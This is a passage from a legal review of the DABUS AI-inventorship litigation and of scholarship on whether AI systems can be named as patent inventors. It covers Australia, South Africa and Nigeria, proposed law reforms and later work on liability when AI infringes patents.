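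The Full Court did not decide that AI-generated inventions are unpatentable. The parties had agreed that DABUS was the inventor and Thaler was not, but the judges pointed out that who counts as an inventor is a question of law. Nobody had explored whether the application had a human inventor. If they had, the court might have needed to consider that Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in DABUS's source code, and paid to maintain and run the system. The judges therefore rejected Beach's premise that excluding DABUS would leave every invention devised by an AI system without a patent.

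Thaler sought permission to appeal to the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court. Spoor & Fisher report that the court refused on 11 November 2022 because it did not consider the case "the appropriate vehicle" for the questions he wanted to raise.

### Oriakhogba's questions after the reversal

Oriakhogba published his follow-up in 2021, when Beach's judgment still stood. He asked whether recognising AI inventors without reforming the law would undermine the concept of human inventorship that underlies patent protection in both countries. He also asked whether the South African grant and the Australian judgment could withstand judicial scrutiny under existing law. He examined the two countries' statutes and cases alongside the PCT.

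Mupangavanhu cites the paper for two points against the decisions: the South African Act refers to people with personal pronouns, never "it", and an AI system cannot hold rights or assign them to a human owner. The second point resembles the argument about standing that Adaka and Olubiyi drew from Oriakhogba's Nigerian article. It is more damaging in South Africa, where an applicant who is not the inventor must have acquired the right to apply from the inventor.

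The Full Court answered Oriakhogba's second question for Australia less than nine months after Beach's ruling. In South Africa, its judgment is at most persuasive. The history of the Australian statutes has no direct bearing on the South African Act, but the court's reasoning about title does, because the South African phrase "acquiring from him the right to apply" is, if anything, narrower than the Australian "derives title". Adams & Adams made the same comparison on the day of Beach's judgment, and doubted that his conclusion would apply in South Africa even if it was right in Australia.

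The pronouns are weaker evidence because, as the firm's *AI as Inventor Article* notes, the South African Act also uses "him" and "his" for applicants and patentees, who can be companies. The article suggests reading "acquiring" broadly enough to cover the owner of a machine. It draws an analogy with the Agricultural Pests Act 1983, which treats goods that someone obtains through controlled plants or animals as acquired. But a pest-control statute is a poor guide to the Patents Act, which concerns acquiring a right to apply rather than acquiring a thing.

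### The case for the grant

Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), two legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, gave the fullest defence of the South African patent. In *AI inventorship*, they argued that the grant was the right decision "whether intentional or not". South African courts interpret statutes in light of their purpose. The Patents Act contains little about its own aims, so Thaldar and Naidoo took them from the government's 2018 intellectual property policy, which lists innovation, research and economic growth among the purposes of patents. They argued that patents for AI-generated inventions would serve those purposes, and that "inventor" should therefore include AI systems.

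They had two replies to the objection that a machine has no rights to pass on. The first is that an inventor need not have legal personality when someone applies for the patent. If a human inventor dies before filing, for example, the estate can apply, and the application still names the dead inventor. The second is that the Act requires proof of title, but the proof need not be an assignment. Thaler could prove his title by showing that he owned DABUS, since in South African law the owner of a thing also owns its fruits. They stressed that DABUS would still be property, not a legal person, even though it could invent.

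The example of the dead inventor does not help much, because the inventor had rights while alive, which passed to the estate under the law of succession, whereas DABUS never had any. The point about proof is better, because regulation 22(1)(d) allows "other proof". But to rely on it, Thaler would have had to tell the registrar that he claimed through ownership of the machine, and his P3 form gave no basis for his title. A court would also have to accept that ownership of the machine extends to an intangible invention.

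Thaldar and Naidoo relied heavily on Beach's judgment, which they said had vindicated the grant. The Full Court's reversal removed that support and cast doubt on Beach's method. A South African court could still prefer a purposive reading, but it could not determine from a general aim such as innovation whom the Act means by "inventor".

Okorie had already made a related objection in reply to an earlier version of their argument. She accepted that AI systems can invent and that naming a human in their place would be factually wrong. But she said that anyone reading the law purposively should also ask why it requires applicants to name an inventor. She suggested that one reason may be to make someone responsible for the choices behind an invention and for any harm it causes. Limiting inventorship to humans might then help maintain ethical standards in how people invent.

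She is right to ask what the specific requirement is for, but responsibility for harm is not the most convincing answer. Being named on a patent does not ordinarily make an inventor liable for what others do with the invention, and Thaler would still be answerable for his own conduct as patentee. The official explanation of the Australian regulation gives a more concrete purpose, which is that the inventor's name makes clear whether the applicant is entitled to the patent. Adams & Adams explain the South African requirement in the same way. Naming DABUS does not serve this purpose, because nobody can trace a right back to it.

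Mhangwane and Cochrane concluded that the CIPC should have rejected the application, and repeated the argument on TechCentral in December 2022. They do not oppose recognising AI inventors in principle, but think it would require new legislation. Their argument about proof of title is the strongest one against the patent, because it succeeds even if "inventor" can include a machine. Their doubt that naming Thaler as the inventor would have helped is less convincing, since an applicant who really is the inventor does not have to prove that he acquired the right from anyone else.

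### Whether the patent would survive a challenge

Mupangavanhu still treated the patent as granted in 2025 and mentioned no attempt to revoke it. The patent could nonetheless have lapsed if Thaler stopped paying renewal fees. A competitor would have little reason to pay for a revocation case unless Thaler tried to enforce it.

If someone brought a case, Thaler would have to defend both naming DABUS as the inventor and his own title. He would probably lose on title, since section 27(1) requires him to have acquired the right to apply from the inventor. He could argue that he was the inventor, as German and Swiss authorities have accepted, but this would contradict the patent, which names DABUS.

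Thaler would be in a better position with a Nigerian patent than with his South African one, although neither country's patent office carries out substantive examination. South Africa requires every applicant to identify the inventor, and applicants who are not the inventor must also prove their title. Nigeria does not always require a named inventor, and it gives title to the first to file. A challenger in South Africa could also attack Thaler's entitlement in revocation proceedings, but the Nigerian grounds for annulment do not allow this.

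Nigeria is less favourable to Thaler than South Africa in one respect. South Africa has written the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) into its Patents Act, so the PCT route he used there is secure. Nigeria has not written the treaty into its law, so he would be safer filing directly in Nigeria.

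## How the article was received and what reforms were proposed

Only two papers by other scholars appear to cite Oriakhogba's article, one by Adaka and Olubiyi (2022) and one by Mupangavanhu (2025). There appears to be no published criticism of it, but so few people have written about it that this is not much of an endorsement.

### What others cite the article for

Adaka and Olubiyi cite the article three times. Two citations are for background on what Thaler says DABUS invented and on his argument that the machine was the inventor and he was its assignee. The third is for the argument about standing, an important part of their case that Nigerian law excludes AI inventors. But they give no page number for it and also cite a Nigerian case, *NBA v Fawehinmi*, so it is hard to tell how much of the reasoning is Oriakhogba's.

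They are clearer about his follow-up paper, reporting that he thought the South African office and the Australian judge had both made mistakes because neither had properly analysed the relevant provisions. They agree, and add that an AI system does not need a patent as an incentive, since it will invent with or without one. Their support is not fully independent, because Olubiyi and Oriakhogba had written a textbook together, *Intellectual Property Law in Nigeria* (2021).

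Mupangavanhu, who works at the same university as Oriakhogba, cites the Nigerian article only in passing. She identifies it once, in a footnote on the lack of an agreed definition of AI. In later footnotes she gives only "Oriakhogba (2021)", which could mean either of his DABUS articles. Most of these footnotes concern South African law, so they probably refer to the follow-up. A few could refer to either article, including the one attached to the warning that AI might lead patent offices to grant "junk patents".

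### Who the law should treat as the inventor

Adaka and Olubiyi do not want courts or patent offices to stretch the existing law to cover AI. They think legislation should anticipate new technology, and they expect the question to arise in Nigeria as its National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics develops. One option would be to give AI systems general legal personality, but they think the legal theory for this would take years to develop. They prefer to amend particular provisions, including section 2 of the Patents and Designs Act.

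Their paper alternates between two versions of this amendment. In the first, the Act would recognise an AI system as an inventor and presume that its owner holds the rights and bears the liabilities. In the second, the Act would treat the owner or operator as the inventor. The second version resembles copyright law in Britain and New Zealand, where the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it.

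Under the first version, a Nigerian patent could name DABUS as the true inventor, and the Act would need a rule on who signs the inventor's declaration on its behalf. Under the second, the patent would name Thaler, who could sign the declaration himself. The second version fits the Act more easily, but the public record would not show that a machine devised the invention.

Thaler would not need either version to obtain a patent, because Nigerian law already gives the right to whoever files first. But both could protect him if a rival copied DABUS's unpublished output and filed first. Section 2(3) transfers a patent only to a *person* whose invention the applicant took without consent, so Thaler could not rely on it if DABUS was the sole inventor. He could if the Act treated him as the inventor or let him exercise the machine's rights.

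The second version has a gap, because an AI system's owner and its operator may be different parties. If a hospital licenses a drug-discovery system from a software company and finds a new drug with it, the hospital and the company could both claim to be the inventor. Adaka and Olubiyi do not say whose claim should prevail.

They also suggest that the patent registry could adopt policies on AI until the legislature acts. This is hard to reconcile with their view that patent offices cannot resolve the question, because a policy could not change what "true inventor" means in the Act. A policy could still help by explaining when an application needs a declaration from the inventor, which the Act leaves unclear.

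Igbokwe thinks courts and patent offices could solve the problem without new legislation, by treating the programmer, the owner or another human participant as the inventor. She developed this proposal from British and American law, and none of her 233 endnotes cites Oriakhogba or any Nigerian or South African patent law.

Igbokwe relies on an American doctrine called simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. Inventors normally conceive an invention before they reduce it to practice by making it work. In unpredictable fields such as biotechnology, American courts accept that the two can happen at the same moment. In *Amgen v Chugai* (1991), for example, a US appeals court held that nobody had conceived the isolated DNA for a human hormone until someone had isolated it. Igbokwe argues that an AI system's output can be just as unpredictable, and that its owner may not foresee an invention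 but could conceive it on seeing the result and understanding its significance.

However, this doctrine concerns when someone conceived an invention, not who conceived it. A person who reads a complete invention in a machine's output has learned of it, which is not obviously the same as conceiving it. Igbokwe partly accepts this, because she would also require evidence that the person contributed to the inventive concept. But if Thaler's account of DABUS is true, no person contributed to it, so her proposal would not help him.

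One of her reasons for reform is also weak. She worries that AI inventions without an inventor would automatically become prior art (what the public already knows) and so make many later inventions obvious. Patents would not prevent this, because patent offices publish the inventions they protect, which also makes them prior art. She argues more convincingly that companies have less reason to invest in machines that invent if they cannot patent the results.

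Her proposal would also change less in Nigeria than in Britain or the United States. Under the first-to-file rule, it would mainly affect whose name appears on the patent and who could object if someone else filed first.

### Whether AI-generated inventions need separate rules

Mupangavanhu wants to change both whom a patent application names as inventor and what an invention must achieve to deserve a patent. She accepts that an AI system cannot be an inventor under current law, but does not think its inventions should therefore fall into the public domain. Following the German DABUS decision, she would let owners list themselves as inventors if they state that AI generated the invention.

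This would remove the advantage that British law gives applicants who don't disclose AI's role. But Mupangavanhu also agrees with Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, that taking credit for a machine's work is unfair to real inventors. Disclosure only partly answers this objection, since the owner would still be called the inventor.

She would also add separate rules to South Africa's Patents Act, with a higher threshold for AI-generated inventions. At present, an invention must not be obvious to a person skilled in the field. She doubts that this test suits machines that draw conclusions from huge amounts of data, and suggests asking instead whether an AI system could reproduce the invention. She fears that without a higher threshold, patent offices would grant junk patents that companies could use to threaten genuine innovators.

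She finds some support for special rules in the intellectual property protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, adopted in February 2023. Article 17 allows states to protect "emerging technologies" through existing rights or new regimes designed for the purpose. But it is unclear whether this covers what AI systems invent as well as the systems themselves.

A higher threshold would be hard to apply in South Africa or Nigeria. Without substantive examination, nobody would check whether an invention met the threshold unless someone challenged the patent in court. Stricter rules would also give applicants a reason to hide their use of AI, which would undermine the disclosure that Mupangavanhu wants.

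Her argument about disclosure has another problem. She says that restricting patents would be justified for "black box" systems, whose workings even their developers cannot explain, because an applicant might be unable to disclose the invention fully. But TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires enough detail for a skilled person to carry out the invention, not an account of how the inventor thought of it. A manufacturer with good drawings could make Thaler's food container without knowing anything about DABUS.

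### Nigerian practitioners and government policy

Nigerian lawyers who wrote about AI and patents in 2025 did not cite Oriakhogba either, although they considered much the same question. Chinedo, who concluded that a patent cannot name an AI system as inventor, wrote that every patent office and court to examine the issue had ruled against DABUS. He left out the South African grant, which matters to Nigerian readers because their own registry, like South Africa's, checks only formalities. Even if he meant only the offices and courts that considered the question, he overlooked Justice Beach's ruling for Thaler, which the Full Court later reversed.

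Chinedo thinks legislation would be the best way to decide who owns what AI systems produce. He lists the system's owner, developer, trainer and user as candidates, and points out that contracts can allocate ownership among them. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign to the user any rights the company has in ChatGPT's output. But such a term can transfer only rights that already exist, so it might settle a dispute between OpenAI and a user but could not make an invention patentable.

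The Nigerian law firm G Elias came closer to a literal reading of the Act. In *Artificial Intelligence And Patent Law* (2025), the firm mentions the South African grant and asks whether the first-to-file rule in section 2(1) would allow the owners of AI systems to patent AI-generated inventions. It does not answer directly, saying only that AI-*assisted* inventions should qualify, and it calls even this view speculative.

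G Elias also doubts that an AI system should be named as the inventor. The firm describes a patent as a bargain in which society rewards inventors for sharing what they know, and says an AI system has no stake in this bargain because exclusive rights cannot motivate it. Since the people who own and operate the system are responsible for harmful inventions, the firm argues that they should also receive the benefits. This is a reasonable argument for giving owners the patent, but it does not help to choose between an owner and an operator who both want it.

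CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, reviewed the African Union's AI strategy and policy documents from seven countries, including Nigeria, for its 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa*. As of July 2026, none of these documents resolved whether AI-generated inventions are patentable.

Nigeria's strategy, which CIPIT discusses from an August 2024 draft, applies the existing Patents and Designs Act to innovations such as algorithms and AI models. This concerns protection for people who develop AI, not who, if anyone, should be named as the inventor of what their systems produce. Côte d'Ivoire and Lesotho go further by calling for new rules on AI-generated creations, and Lesotho's draft policy mentions ownership, but neither country specifies what the rules should be. The African Union wants countries to harmonise their intellectual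 property laws regionally, but it doesn't propose a rule on inventorship either.

CIPIT argues that such documents can still influence later legislation by putting a problem on the agenda and committing ministries to address it. Kenya's strategy, for instance, includes a promise to review intellectual property law. Nigeria's is less useful to reformers because it relies on the existing Act and does not identify inventorship as a gap. CIPIT also warns that governments may fail to act on their strategies.

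### Oriakhogba's later work on AI

Oriakhogba has since turned from whether an AI system can be an inventor to who is responsible when it infringes a patent. Adaka and Olubiyi had raised the question of infringement in 2022. They suggested holding the owner vicariously liable for what the system does and temporarily banning the use of an infringing system, a ban they compared to a jail term.

In *Situating liability for patent infringement by Artificial Intelligence Systems in South Africa*, Mukwevho and Oriakhogba (2024) ask who, if anyone, should be liable when an AI system infringes a patent, and how courts should assess that liability. They approach the question through causation in delict, the South African equivalent of tort law, and present it as a further difficulty with granting patents that name AI systems as inventors.

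They start from the premise that developing and training an AI system, and using it to invent, inevitably involve access to patent-protected information, perhaps without the patentee's permission. Whether such access amounts to infringement is debatable, because patent offices publish patents so that others can learn from them, and a patent normally restricts making, using or selling the invention, not reading about it. The case for liability is stronger if a system carries out a patented process, or if its owner manufactures a product that someone else has patented.

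Oriakhogba also co-edited LexisNexis' *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* (2023) with Caroline Ncube, Tobias Schonwetter and Isaac Rutenberg. The four editors wrote the opening chapter, on the challenges and opportunities of AI for Africa, and the closing one, on policy and legal recommendations. The book covers subjects from human rights to mining, but none of its sixteen chapter titles mentions inventorship. Olubiyi co-wrote a chapter on AI in legal process and business. Chijioke Okorie, who criticised the South African grant, wrote about intellectual property strategies for AI beyond formal protection.

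Oriakhogba returned to DABUS in an episode of the Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law's *SAIL Series*, a podcast about AI and law with a focus on Africa. The discussion covered the ownership of AI inventions and the position in China, Australia and South Africa. The episode's description mentions Nigeria's Copyright Act but not the patent statute he examined in his 2021 article.
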